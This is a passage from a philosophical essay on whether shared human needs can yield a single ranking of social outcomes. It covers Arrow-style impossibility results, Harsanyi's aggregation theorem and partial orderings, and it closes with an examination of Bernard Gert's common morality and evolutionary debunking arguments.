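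The belief that meeting each need more fully is better settles how people rank two worlds when one dominates the other, while single-peakedness limits how they can rank options that involve a tradeoff. If there were only one need, this belief would be the stronger restriction because everyone would have the same ranking, but it is too weak to prevent cycles when there are several needs.

Shared needs lead to single-peaked preferences in one important case. Suppose a government divides a fixed budget between food and safety, and everyone values an extra unit of either good less the more of it they have. Each person then has one favourite division and likes the others less the further they are from it. If the budget must also pay for freedom, the possible divisions no longer lie on a line. A, B and C are divisions of this kind, each sharing six points among three needs.

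Le Breton and Weymark describe another case with two goods, in which each person's exchange rate stays the same however much of each good there is. The group can then adopt the median rate. Suppose Cara joins Ann and Ben and values a point of safety at 1.2 points of freedom. Ann's rate is 2 and Ben's is 1, so Cara's is the median. The two countries would tie at a rate of 1.5. Cara's rate is lower, so the country with warrants wins, as it would in a majority vote.

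Unlike an average, the median rate doesn't depend on which good we use to measure the other. For an even number of people, the group can always use the lower of the two middle rates. This rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions and is probably the most promising way to combine the rankings of people with the same needs, but it doesn't extend to three goods, even at constant rates.

### The theorem for public goods

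Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, proved a general result about people who want more of everything. A world in their theorem consists of amounts of three or more public goods, which are goods that everyone shares, such as clean air or safe streets. Each amount can be any number from zero upwards, and each person has a complete ranking of the worlds that meets three conditions:

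- It is *strictly monotonic*: a world with more of one good and no less of any other is better.
- It is *continuous*: if x is better than y, so is any world close enough to x.
- It is *convex*: if x is at least as good as y, so is any mixture of x and y.

People may have any combination of rankings that meet these conditions. Kalai and colleagues proved that no rule can then give the group a complete ranking and also satisfy unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and nondictatorship. Le Breton and Weymark show that the argument also works for two goods. So if Ann, Ben and Cara's exchange rates change as a good becomes scarce, using the median rate can't give them a complete group ranking and meet all three requirements.

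The proof starts with sets of three worlds. If people can rank three worlds in all thirteen ways, Arrow's theorem applies to those three, and someone must be a dictator over them. If a second such set shares two worlds with the first, the same person must be dictator over both sets, because two people can't both always get their way about the shared pair. Kalai and colleagues showed that chains of these sets connect all the pairs of worlds that involve a tradeoff, so one person is dictator over all of those pairs. In the remaining pairs, one world dominates the other, so everyone ranks them the same way.

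Le Breton and Weymark give an example with four options. Everybody ranks last the fourth option, which could be famine, but may rank the other three in any way. Any rule that meets the Pareto and independence conditions still has a dictator.

Most other restrictions that seem natural in economics and politics also fail to avoid Arrow's impossibility. Kim Border showed in 1984 that Arrow's conditions are still inconsistent when everybody has an ideal world and prefers worlds closer to it, if worlds vary in two or more dimensions. In *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution*, Le Breton and Trannoy (1987) showed that the impossibility also remains when everybody agrees that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality. So people could share both their needs and a concern for equality and still have no way of combining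 their rankings that meets Arrow's conditions.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, avoid the impossibility by allowing mixtures of options and giving up transitivity. In their example, 100 delegates choose between four budgets, and majorities form a cycle over three of them. Their rule selects a compromise that gives one budget a weight of two thirds and two others a weight of one sixth each. They assume that people compare mixtures by asking which is more likely to yield an option they prefer.

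For Farah, Sam and Lee, the rule gives an equal mixture of A, B and C, which would score (2, 2, 2) as a compromise. Two of the three people prefer this to each of the original worlds. But by their weights, Farah and Sam would prefer (2.3, 2.3, 1.4). The rule may help a parliament choose a budget, but it doesn't give the transitive ranking that the argument from shared needs is supposed to provide.

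Arrow requires a rule to work even for combinations of rankings that nobody will ever see, and someone might object that it should only have to work for the rankings people actually have. Roberts points out that we can avoid relying on hypothetical rankings if there are enough worlds and people's actual rankings of them are varied enough. There are enough worlds, because the argument from shared needs is about every possible world. The objection would be stronger if people's actual rankings were all alike, but then there would be little to combine.

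### Using more than people's rankings

Arrow's rules ignore how much better one world is than another for each person, and who is worse off. In 1970, Sen showed that measuring the size of each person's gains doesn't help if we can't compare one person's gains with another's. Roberts explains that this is because, to say that Farah's gain from B to A is large, we have to compare it with her gain from some third world, and independence rules that out when the group is ranking A and B.

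Comparing well-being between people helps. If we can compare gains but not levels of well-being, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions rank worlds by a weighted sum of people's well-being. If we can compare levels but not gains, the rules rank worlds by the well-being of one person in each. When we treat everyone alike and give the worse off at least as much weight as the better off, that person must be the worst off. If the numbers in the table are comparable, A, B and C tie under both approaches, because each world has a total of 6 and its worst-off person is at 1.7.

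Roberts adds that few rules are possible even when we can compare both people's gains and their levels. Suppose a rule says that a society of two people is equally good when both have 10 as when one has 8 and the other 14. Then it must also say that 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, are as good as 10 each, because we can't distinguish these comparisons without a fixed point on the scale. So the rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Shared needs might let biology supply a fixed point, the level at which a person's needs are met. We would still have to decide how averse to inequality the rule should be.

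Harsanyi reached a weighted sum in a different way. His *aggregation theorem* of 1955, which doesn't involve the impartial observer, is about lotteries. Suppose that each person has a complete ranking of lotteries that fits expected utility theory, and that the group has one too. Each ranking then has a utility function, and a lottery is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose also that whenever everybody thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, so does the group. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, set it out, the group's utility function must then be

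*U* = *θ*₁*u*₁ + *θ*₂*u*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*u*ₙ + *γ*

where each *u* is one person's utility function, each *θ* is a weight of zero or more, and *γ* is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it doesn't fully supply what the argument from shared needs was missing. If Farah, Sam and Lee each have a weight of 1, then A, B and C tie at 6. If we double Farah's weight, the totals become 8.5 for A, 7.7 for B and 7.8 for C, which matches her own ranking. Doubling Sam's or Lee's weight instead gives that person's ranking. In this example, even 1% of extra weight would have the same effect. We could also give Farah a weight of 1 and the others 0, so Harsanyi's conditions don't even exclude a dictator.

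Equal weights would favour Farah if we tripled her utilities, which is the same problem we had with tripling Ann's scores. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, describes the weights as almost arbitrary unless we fix the utility functions first. Philippe Mongin proved in 1994 that if a single rule has to work for all utility functions and meets a form of independence, its weights must stay the same from case to case. If the rule also treats everyone alike, the weights must be equal. But Mongin's rule takes the utility numbers as given, so equal weights are fair only if one unit means the same for Farah as for Sam.

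Another method scores each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best, then adds the scores across people. The result can change when we add or remove an extreme option, so the method violates Arrow's independence condition. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that relaxing this condition amounts to allowing some comparisons between people that the condition had ruled out. Someone who believes in shared needs could set 0 at starvation and 1 at having every need met. That seems less arbitrary than most scales, but it assumes that going from starvation to having every need met is an equally large improvement for everyone.

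Like Harsanyi's argument about the impartial observer, the aggregation theorem assumes completeness, so it can't establish it. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove a version without that assumption in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019). In their example, somebody prefers two units of either fame or love to one unit of the other, but can't rank one unit of each. The same person cares about money only as a tiebreaker, which is how strict priority for needs treats wants. The group's ranking still comes from a sum of individual values, though each value may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. So we can add up people's values even under strict priority for needs, but the sum can leave some worlds unranked.

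### Leaving worlds unranked

Arrow's proof relied on the group ranking A against C. If the group can leave them unranked, the argument from Farah and Lee to a single person fails. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, worked out what follows if the group's ranking must be transitive but need not be complete, and the rule still has to meet Arrow's other conditions except the ban on dictators.

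He proved that there must be an *oligarchy*, a set of people that can range from one person to the whole population. If all its members strictly prefer one option to another, so does the whole group. If two members have opposite strict preferences about a pair of options, the whole group leaves that pair unranked. The preferences of people outside the oligarchy don't affect either result.

If the oligarchy is Farah, Sam and Lee, the group leaves A, B and C unranked against one another but ranks all three above (1, 1, 1). If it is only Farah and Sam, the group also ranks A above C, the only comparison among the three worlds on which they agree. If it is Farah alone, the group ranks every pair. Weymark describes this as a tradeoff between sharing power widely and making the ranking as complete as possible.

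If the rule treats everyone alike, then everyone belongs to the oligarchy. Weymark shows that a slightly stronger Pareto condition then leaves only one rule, under which x is at least as good as y exactly when every person thinks so. This rule is much like dominance, with people in place of needs. It never produces a cycle or overrules anybody, and in a finite set of worlds there is always at least one that no other beats. But it leaves many pairs of worlds unranked. If ten people's weights are spread evenly over the possible combinations, the probability that all ten put A and B in the same order is about 0.3%.

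We could say instead that A and B tie whenever people disagree about them. Sen showed that a rule of this kind meets similar conditions, but it isn't fully transitive. Suppose we improve A slightly, to (3.1, 2, 1). Farah still prefers it to B, and Sam and Lee still prefer B, so both versions of A tie with B, even though everybody prefers the improved A to the original.

Under Weymark's rule for equal treatment, everyone has a veto. If anyone strictly prefers x to y, the group never ranks y at least as high as x. Pini and colleagues call a person with this power a *weak dictator*. They allow individuals' rankings to be partial too, and show that a rule can then satisfy unanimity and independence without an ordinary dictator.

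Suppose, though, that the group's ranking must always rank its best worlds against one another, or must always do so for its worst worlds. Pini and colleagues prove that with at least two people and three options, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence must have at least one weak dictator. So even if the ranking can leave pairs in the middle unranked, at least one person keeps a veto.

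### When people reserve judgment

Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to people whose rankings of lotteries are partial. Such a person has a set of utility functions, perhaps one for each exchange rate they consider reasonable, and ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Danan and colleagues prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, each of the group's utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each person's set.

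This result is more hopeful than Arrow's, since it allows everybody's views to count. The group's ranking can be complete even when no individual's is. It can also be partial when every individual's is complete, as in Sen's partial comparability, which admits several sets of weights. Harsanyi left the group to decide how much each person counts, but here the group also has to decide which of each person's utility functions to use.

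Danan finds that the hopeful result fails if one rule has to handle all possible sets of utility functions. He assumes that the rule doesn't treat all options as equally good, that it ranks two options as equal if everyone is certain they are equal, and that it meets a form of Arrow's independence condition. He proves that such a rule can't both give a complete ranking and always keep the ranking of two options the same when each is mixed with the same third option.

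If the group gives up completeness, it can rank one option above another when every weighted sum in a set ranks them that way. To keep completeness, it can instead judge each option by the least favourable of those sums. Both methods require a set of admissible weights, and Danan's conditions don't determine which set to use.

In all these results, the group's ranking preserves people's agreement that one option is at least as good as another. Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura think that if no individual considers x at least as good as y, the group shouldn't either, even if some individuals can't compare the two. This seems reasonable, since people may have good grounds for withholding judgment.

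The principle causes trouble when people are unsure about the facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians are considering a reform. In one possible future, the first politician gains 30 and the second loses 70, and in the other future their outcomes are swapped. Both think the probability of the first future could be anything from 20% to 80%. At 80% the first politician expects to gain 10, and at 20% the second does, so neither will say that keeping the present policy is at least as good. Under the principle, the group can't say so either. But the reform causes a total loss of 40 in both futures, so a group that gives both politicians equal weight should reject it.

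Kurata and Nakamura prove that when people's tastes differ enough, the principle usually forces the group to adopt one person's tastes and ignore everyone else's. The group can count several people's tastes only if those people all have the same exact probabilities. Sharing a range of probabilities, as the two politicians do, isn't enough. The group doesn't have to follow one person's tastes if we apply the principle only where people's tastes don't conflict, but they do conflict in many of the tradeoffs between people with the same needs.

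When the probabilities are known and only people's values are uncertain, the principle doesn't require a dictator. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) shows that the group then has to take account of every combination of individual utility functions. The result assumes that every function ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way, such as famine and plenty. If everyone has the same set of utility functions, and the group also respects ordinary unanimous agreement, the group has to have that set too.

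Suppose shared needs lead everyone to accept that a point of safety is worth between one and two points of freedom, and nobody can narrow this down further. Nobody can then rank the country with the powerful police against the country with warrants. Danan and colleagues' conditions would let the group pick a rate of 1.2 and prefer the country with warrants. Kurata and Nakamura's principle requires the group to leave the two countries unranked, because every member does. A government might reject the principle because it has to decide how much power to give the police, but it couldn't claim to have derived the rate of 1.2 from its citizens' needs.

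## Agreement on harms without agreement on which is worse

Bernard Gert believed that all rational people recognise the same basic harms but need not agree on which is worse. He thought that some disagreements about how much freedom to give up for safety would remain however much information people had. Gert (1998) describes morality as an informal system that always gives people a range of acceptable options but doesn't always give them one right answer. He first published the theory in 1970.

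### Five harms and ten rules

Gert (1989), in *Morality versus Slogans*, lists five basic harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He calls something a harm if you would avoid it, for yourself and your friends, unless you had a reason not to. A person who makes no effort to avoid losing an arm needs a reason, unlike someone who makes no effort to avoid books.

Gert defines a reason as a belief that you or someone else will avoid a harm or gain a good. The reason also has to be adequate, meaning good enough to justify the harm you accept. It is irrational to cut off your arm to win a 25-cent bet, but not to let a surgeon amputate it to stop bone cancer from spreading. A lecture on the University of Pittsburgh's website, which uses Gert's terms, adds that it isn't irrational to jump in front of a speeding truck to save a child. It also isn't irrational for vandals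 to harm other people for no reason, if they are sure nobody will catch them, so people can be rational in this sense without being moral.

People need morality because they are vulnerable and fallible. *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* (Gert 2011) explains that beings whom nobody could hurt wouldn't need a moral system, and that beings who never made mistakes would need only a statement of its purposes, without rules. If vulnerable and fallible people want to agree on a system for everybody, and rely only on beliefs that all rational people share, Gert thinks they would all support the same ten rules. Five forbid causing the five harms. The others forbid deceiving, cheating and breaking promises, and require people to obey the law and do the duties of their job or position. Morality also encourages people to prevent and relieve harm, but rarely requires them to.

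The rules have exceptions. Someone considering breaking a rule should ask whether they would be willing for everyone to know that it may be broken in the same kind of situation. Every rational person would let doctors cause pain to save the life of a patient who consents. If the patient refuses, rational people disagree about whether to allow it.

Gert compares morality to a game of backyard basketball. The players must agree on nearly all the rules before they can start, but they have no referee to settle the remaining disputes. He thinks most moral questions have one right answer, and that we overlook these questions because nobody discusses them. He is probably right about the questions people face from day to day, but most of those involve no difficult tradeoff. For example, people can see that it is wrong to break a stranger's leg for fun without weighing one harm against another.

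### The speed limit

Gert (2010), in *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, asks whether a country should limit speeds on its highways to 100, 110 or 120 km/h. Lower limits, he says, lead to fewer deaths. If the highest limit led to the fewest deaths instead, perhaps because cars would travel at more even speeds, it would be the one right answer by dominance, since it would also restrict freedom least. To simplify the choice, he assumes that the only harm of a lower limit is lost freedom and the only harm of a higher one is extra deaths. He then considers four cases, in which each increase of 10 km/h causes 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 more deaths a year.

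He expects all equally informed rational people to choose 100 km/h at 10,000 deaths. But he thinks no number above zero is so small that they would all have to choose 120, since some people think life is infinitely precious. He doesn't say where disagreement begins, but he is confident that for some numbers informed and impartial people will disagree, because they rank lives and freedom differently.

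For example, suppose Ann would accept up to 50 deaths a year for each 10 km/h increase in the speed limit, and Ben would accept up to 2,000. Cara would accept 1,500 to raise the limit from 100 to 110, but only 500 to raise it again, because she thinks extra speed matters less once people can drive fairly fast.

| Extra deaths for each 10 km/h | Ann's choice | Cara's choice | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
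| 10 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They agree in the first and last cases and disagree in the other two, though they all consider death and loss of freedom harms. If someone who thinks life is infinitely precious joins them, the group will agree only in the last case.

A follower of Rawls might say that everyone should choose 100 km/h in all four cases, because people should make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Gert considers this a plausible strategy but not the only one. He mentions a Swedish policy of not resuscitating newborns who weigh less than 750 grams, even though 1% of them might develop normally, because the same money could prevent far more harm elsewhere in the health service. Supporters of this policy don't put the worst-off patient first, but Gert doesn't consider them irrational.

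Choices within one person's life follow the same pattern. It is irrational to choose death over the pain of having a tooth filled. But a person with a painful terminal illness may rationally choose to die early or to live as long as possible. Gert thinks there is no precise amount of suffering at which it becomes rational to prefer death, though in most cases it is clear whether the choice is rational.

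The agreement about 10,000 deaths depends on impartiality as well as rationality, because Gert doesn't think it is irrational to harm others. A driver who wanted a shorter journey, and whose own risk was small, might rationally prefer the highest limit however much it harmed other people, and would have to give it up only if he were impartial. Gert has no survey showing that impartial people would all choose 100 km/h, and relies on his own judgment that 10,000 deaths would be enough to make them do so.

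### Disagreements that facts don't settle

Gert thinks most moral disagreement is about the facts. In 1989 he reported that every moral disagreement he had come across in seven years on a hospital ethics committee was based on a factual one. But such committees often discuss what would be best for a particular patient, and people who all want to help that patient have less to disagree about than members of a parliament, who could have perfect accident statistics and still be divided over the speed limit.

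Gert identifies four other sources of disagreement, which can remain when people agree on all the facts of a case:

- People rank the harms and benefits differently.
- They disagree about whether the moral rules protect anyone besides moral agents (those whom we hold responsible for their actions), and how strongly.
- They make different estimates of what would happen if everyone knew that a certain kind of act was allowed.
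- They interpret a rule differently. For example, they may disagree about whether dyeing your hair is deception, or whether taking a patient off a ventilator at the patient's request is killing.

People who rank harms differently will accept different amounts of one harm to prevent another. Legalising physician-assisted suicide, for example, would spare some people unwanted suffering but might put pressure on others to die earlier than they want to. Impartial people can disagree about how much relief would justify how many unwanted early deaths. Gert argues that less is at stake than people suppose, because patients can already refuse food and fluids, which he thinks can bring a quick death with little pain. If he is right, information can make a tradeoff smaller, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the harms that remain.

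Disputes about whom the rules protect can also involve tradeoffs. Most people think hurting an animal requires a good reason, though a weaker one than hurting a person does, so they have to decide how much an animal's pain counts against a human benefit. Gert also discusses two philosophers who each thought they had found the right answer about fetuses. Don Marquis argued that killing is wrong because it deprives someone of a future like ours, which a fetus also has. Mary Anne Warren argued that full protection belongs to persons, and that a fetus isn't one. Gert replies that all moral agents want protection for themselves, but some want to extend it to future moral agents and others don't. He thinks no biological discovery would make either position irrational. Knowing what human beings need therefore doesn't help much when people disagree about whose needs count.

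The other two sources have less to do with exchange rates. Two people who rank every possible world the same way may still disagree about whether to allow lies that spare someone's feelings, because one of them expects such permission to destroy trust. Gert thinks evidence usually can't settle these disputes, which depend on how optimistic people are about human nature, and he suspects that optimists also value freedom more. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, he attributes disagreements about what a rule means to the other three sources.

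### Voting on open questions

Plato thought that every moral question had a correct answer, and he wanted a philosopher-king to rule. Gert thinks these views go together, because if there were always a correct answer, whoever was most likely to know it should make the decisions. But if informed and impartial people can disagree without anyone being mistaken, it is more appropriate for all citizens to take part in the decisions. Gert concludes that a moral theory supports democracy only if it leaves some questions open.

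He doesn't think a vote can make something morally right. If a majority votes to take away a minority's freedom without justification, that is unacceptable however large the majority. Voting is a way to choose among options that are already acceptable, and it doesn't make the winner the best of them. If Ann, Cara and Ben vote when each increase in the speed limit causes 1,000 deaths, 110 km/h beats each of the other limits by two votes to one. Their country may then adopt it, but Ann and Ben have no reason to think they were wrong.

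Gert goes too far in claiming that only theories like his support democracy. Someone who believes there is a correct answer may still favor democracy because they doubt that we can tell who knows it, or fear that unelected rulers will serve their own interests. Voters may also be good judges as a group. Condorcet's argument implies that if 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance. If several options are acceptable, drawing lots among them would also pick an acceptable one, so Gert needs another reason to prefer voting, such as respect for each citizen's own ranking.

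### Whether rational people agree by definition

Gert's claim that all rational people avoid the five harms depends on what he means by "rational". The philosopher Ruth Chang reports two definitions in *Two Conceptions of Reasons for Action*. In the formal one, an action is irrational if every fully informed rational person would advise against it, for themselves and for anyone they care about. This defines irrationality in terms of rational people, and Chang notes that it may be circular. In the other, an action is irrational if it significantly increases your risk of suffering one of the five harms and you have no reason that makes it rational. This avoids the circularity, but then rational people avoid these harms by definition unless they have a reason not to, so no fact about human biology could confirm or refute the claim.

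Gert admits that he has "no argument at all" for the claim that everyone agrees on the list. He can only clarify it and ask his readers whether they and their friends avoid these things. This is a reasonable way to defend a list that begins with death and pain. If we treat the definition as a description of a certain kind of person, the claim that nearly everybody is that kind of person is substantive and very plausible.

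The definition also affects how much disagreement there can be. According to McMaster University's *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, a set of course notes on one of his books, Gert counts a reason as adequate if and only if a significant number of otherwise rational people think it is. This test has an advantage over a rule that requires every ranking to agree, because one eccentric can't make it rational to die to avoid a filling. But applying it to speed limits also makes it true by definition that rational people can disagree about them. If significant numbers of people hold each of two rankings, both rankings count as rational, even if one group has made a subtle mistake.

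It is also unclear how many people make a significant number. Suppose one person in 500 would accept 10,000 deaths a year for an extra 10 km/h. If that is enough, Gert's clearest case of agreement is no longer a case of agreement. If it isn't, he has to explain why one in 50 or one in 5 would be enough.

Other philosophers use "irrational" more broadly. In a review of Gert's *Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake (2005) thinks people are also irrational when they act against their own view of what they ought to do. Suppose a commuter believes she ought to vote for a speed limit of 100 km/h but votes for 120 to save herself ten minutes a day. Stratton-Lake would call her vote irrational, though it doesn't harm her. This broader definition wouldn't settle what the limit should be, because it only requires people to follow their own rankings.

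### Whose morality is common

Arras (2009), in *The hedgehog and the Borg*, complains that Gert claims to describe a morality everybody already uses but offers no anthropological evidence that they do. Arras asks why, if agreement is so overwhelming, thinkers as able as Kant and Mill misdescribed that morality. He suspects that Gert tends to find in common morality "what he himself put there".

Gert compares morality to grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state its rules, so even very clever people like Kant and Mill may state them badly. As evidence that the rules exist, he points out how readily everyone condemns people who harm others simply because they dislike them. But a grammarian would check a proposed rule against what many speakers say. Health researchers have done something similar for part of Gert's list of harms by asking people in different countries how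 bad various illnesses are, but this can't support everything he includes in common morality.

The duty to help others is an example. Gert thinks rational people would reject a general duty to help because it would leave them too little freedom to live as they choose. After criticism from the philosopher Dan Brock, he accepted a duty to help only when almost no one else can, the harm is very serious, and helping is practically no burden to you. Arras would keep the first two conditions but require help unless the burden is terrible or unfair. If you could save a stranger's life for a week's wages, you would probably have a duty to do so on Arras's view, but not on Gert's.

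Gert argues that moral requirements must be ones we can obey towards everyone, all the time. We can avoid killing people even while we are asleep, but nobody can help everyone in need. He also thinks that people should be liable to punishment for breaking a moral requirement, but not for merely failing to help. Arras replies that a limited duty to help could apply impartially to anyone in a position to do so, and that some places punish people who fail to help in an emergency. These seem to be good replies. If they are, Gert has put a disputed judgment about how to weigh one person's freedom against another's welfare into the part of morality that everyone is supposed to share.

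Gert may have done the same with harms and goods. He thinks you need a reason to accept a harm but no reason to pass up a good, so you can skip a funny film just because you don't feel like going. Carson (2001), in *Gert on rationality, intrinsic value, and the overridingness of morality*, argues that Gert doesn't adequately defend the priority he gives to avoiding harms. Someone could accept Gert's lists of harms and goods and still think a great pleasure is worth more effort than avoiding a mild pain.

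Removing these disputed parts would leave a smaller common morality with more open questions. It would still be a single morality, whereas the philosopher David Wong thinks human nature permits several sound ones.

### Whether disagreement shows that there is no correct ranking

Gert asks why anyone would expect all rational people to agree on every moral question when they can't agree on the best hitter in the history of baseball. This is a good reason not to expect agreement, but it doesn't show that there is no correct answer. Harsanyi's two doctors disagreed about which patient had the higher fever, even though that question had a correct answer.

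Gert can avoid this objection because he thinks moral answers depend on what informed, impartial and rational people would accept. If they would accept several speed limits, no further fact makes one of them the right one. But moral realists, who think moral facts don't depend on what anyone would accept, will reject that starting point. Carson argues that Gert begs important questions about moral realism, and that his definition of rationality depends on doing so.

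*Gert on Unresolvable Moral Debates* (*Metaphilosophy*, 2007) makes a more limited objection. It accepts that some moral debates have no resolution, but argues that philosophers can use considerations from outside the moral system to support some positions over others, even on abortion. It also argues that doing so need not be arrogant. Gert thinks that people who claim to have the only correct answer must regard everyone who disagrees as uninformed, partial or irrational. But this is true only if informed, impartial and rational people can't make mistakes. A historian can be convinced that a document is forged and still respect a colleague who has studied the same evidence and thinks it is genuine.

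Chang's main criticism of Gert suggests another way one option could be better when both are rational. She thinks he treats reasons as switches that turn an irrational action into a rational one. Suppose you have root canal treatment to prevent much worse pain, and you also believe that the laughing gas will help you understand Hegel. That hope wouldn't be enough to make the treatment rational, but it still counts slightly in its favour. Chang concludes that reasons are more like weights, and that one rational action can have more weight behind it than another.

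If she is right, it could be rational to choose either Ann's or Ben's speed limit even if the reasons for one were stronger. So Gert can't show that neither limit is better just by showing that a rational person could choose either. But even if reasons have weight, we may not always be able to compare the weight of a life with the weight of a small freedom for millions of people.

### A consequentialist with one exchange rate

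Consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are, could accept Gert's list of harms and still insist on a complete ranking. One of them might hold that letting everybody drive 10 km/h faster is worth exactly 500 deaths a year. The right limit would then be 120 km/h if each 10 km/h increase caused 10 or 100 deaths a year, and 100 km/h if it caused 1,000 or 10,000. This view is consistent with Gert's claim that death and loss of freedom are both harms, and even with his procedure for breaking rules, in which people choose whatever would have the best consequences if everyone knew it was allowed.

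Gert considers a unique correct ranking of harms and benefits so implausible that "no one has even attempted to defend it". He argues that even people who care only about pleasure and pain have no agreed way to weigh intense pain for a few against milder pain for many. Adding death and freedom makes the problem harder. Gert sees no reason to think that all informed, impartial and rational people would accept any particular rate for trading one harm or benefit against another.

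The consequentialist can reply that a rate may be correct even if some rational people reject it. Carson thinks that Gert's rejection of utilitarianism depends on an assumption Gert doesn't adequately defend, so a utilitarian may be able to make this reply. But it doesn't explain why the rate should be 500 and not 600. Nor does consequentialism, since people can combine it with different ways of ranking outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Rates of 500 and 600 give the same answer in all four of Gert's cases. They give different answers if each increase causes 550 deaths, and it is hard to see what fact about human needs would favour one rate over the other.

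## Whether human nature permits more than one sound morality

A consequentialist who gives up 10 km/h of speed so that 500 people die instead of 600 can't support the choice with a fact about human bodies. Some philosophers think this is true of every moral judgment, so we can't conclude what is better or what to do even from the fact that people starve without food. If they are right, the argument from shared needs already fails at premise (2), that needs have normative weight. Defenders of that premise usually appeal to what people want, to what is good for a member of our species, or to what morality is for. Some of these appeals limit morality more tightly than others, and the philosopher David Wong uses the last one to argue that human nature permits more than one sound morality.

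### From facts to norms

In *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong accept Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", but deny that this makes facts irrelevant to morality. A physicist's data don't entail a theory either, but they can make it reasonable to believe one. Likewise, facts about how people manage to live well together can make it reasonable to accept a norm. They admit that facts leave morality "radically underdetermined".

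This is a good answer to anyone who thinks biology has no bearing on ethics. But Ann and Ben can't settle their disagreement by experiment, as physicists with rival theories often can, because they don't disagree about any facts.

In 1975, the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that it was time to take ethics "temporarily from the hands of the philosophers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*). Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, replied in *Four Ways of Biologicizing Ethics* (1994) that this could mean several things. Biology might explain how people came to have moral views, or supply facts that lead to new conclusions when combined with principles we already hold. Kitcher has no objection in principle to either, but he rejects Wilson's attempts to use biology to settle whether morality is objective or to discover new basic principles.

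Iodine deficiency during pregnancy can damage a child's brain. This gives anyone who thinks we should protect children's brains a reason to put iodine in salt. That reason depends on both the biological fact and the moral principle, and biology doesn't supply the principle. Premise (2) is therefore safe if it means only that needs matter once we accept that serious harm is bad, as almost everybody does. But accepting this doesn't tell us how to trade one harm for another.

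### What people want

One way to get from needs to norms is through people's aims. Flanagan and colleagues treat moral norms as advice about how to achieve what human beings seek, such as peace, security and friendship. The advice has the form "if you want to secure social cooperation, do this". They add that these aims belong to the species, so the norm still applies to a loner who says he doesn't care about cooperation.

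Biology can tightly limit the means to a given aim. For example, nobody who wants to survive can do without water. Biology is less helpful when aims conflict, as safety and freedom do for Ann and Ben.

Another problem is that people want bad things. Mary Midgley argued in *Beast and Man* (1978) that we can reason from human wants and needs to values, and that anything we want must have something good about it. Cottingham, in *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls*, asks what is good about tormenting the weak. The bully enjoys it, but Cottingham thinks the enjoyment makes the bullying worse. A defender of Midgley could count only the wants that people would keep after careful thought, or those that fit with other people's wants. Those restrictions may well be right, but they come from a moral view about which wants deserve to count.

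In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street gives an evolutionary debunking argument against one possible reply, that our deepest wants help us detect what is good even though they don't make it good. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring.

Street asks anyone who believes in values independent of our attitudes to explain how natural selection is related to those values. If it isn't, we would be extraordinarily lucky to have ended up with the right ones. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The alternative is that our ancestors survived because they could detect what was good. That is a scientific hypothesis, and she thinks it is a poorer one than the simple hypothesis that people with our values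 left more descendants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible reply. Evolution may have given us a general ability to reason, which we then used to work out that pointless suffering is bad, much as we used it to do physics. Buchanan and Powell give this some support in *The Inclusivist Anomaly and the Limits of Evolutionary Explanation*, where they argue that the usual evolutionary account can't explain how inclusive modern morality has become. Concern for strangers on another continent did little to help anyone's ancestors survive or reproduce, so perhaps people reasoned their way to it. But the argument from shared needs relies mainly on our concern for food, safety and family, which natural selection explains very well.

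Moral realists have other replies. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), Scanlon's form of realism avoids Street's dilemma because it doesn't claim that our attitudes track moral truth, though it runs into another version of the problem. Street concludes that what is valuable depends on our attitudes. In his later work *Biology and ethics*, Kitcher says the history of morality can be explained without moral truths, which he thinks supports the similar view that moral judgments express attitudes.

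If Street is right, shared needs can still matter, because nearly everyone values meeting them. But our values are then contingent, which makes a complete ranking harder to defend. If two communities with the same needs still valued safety and freedom differently after reflecting as fully as they could, no further fact would make one of them right.

### What is good for a human being

Philippa Foot tried to explain morality without appealing to people's wants. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that we evaluate human character the same way we evaluate the parts and behaviour of other living things. An oak with weak roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. Ney (2025) explains in *Bio-Constructivism* that for Foot, the part of us that can be morally good or defective is practical reason, our ability to act for reasons. On this view, a miser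 ought to be charitable even if he has no wish to be, and a bully's enjoyment doesn't count in favour of bullying.

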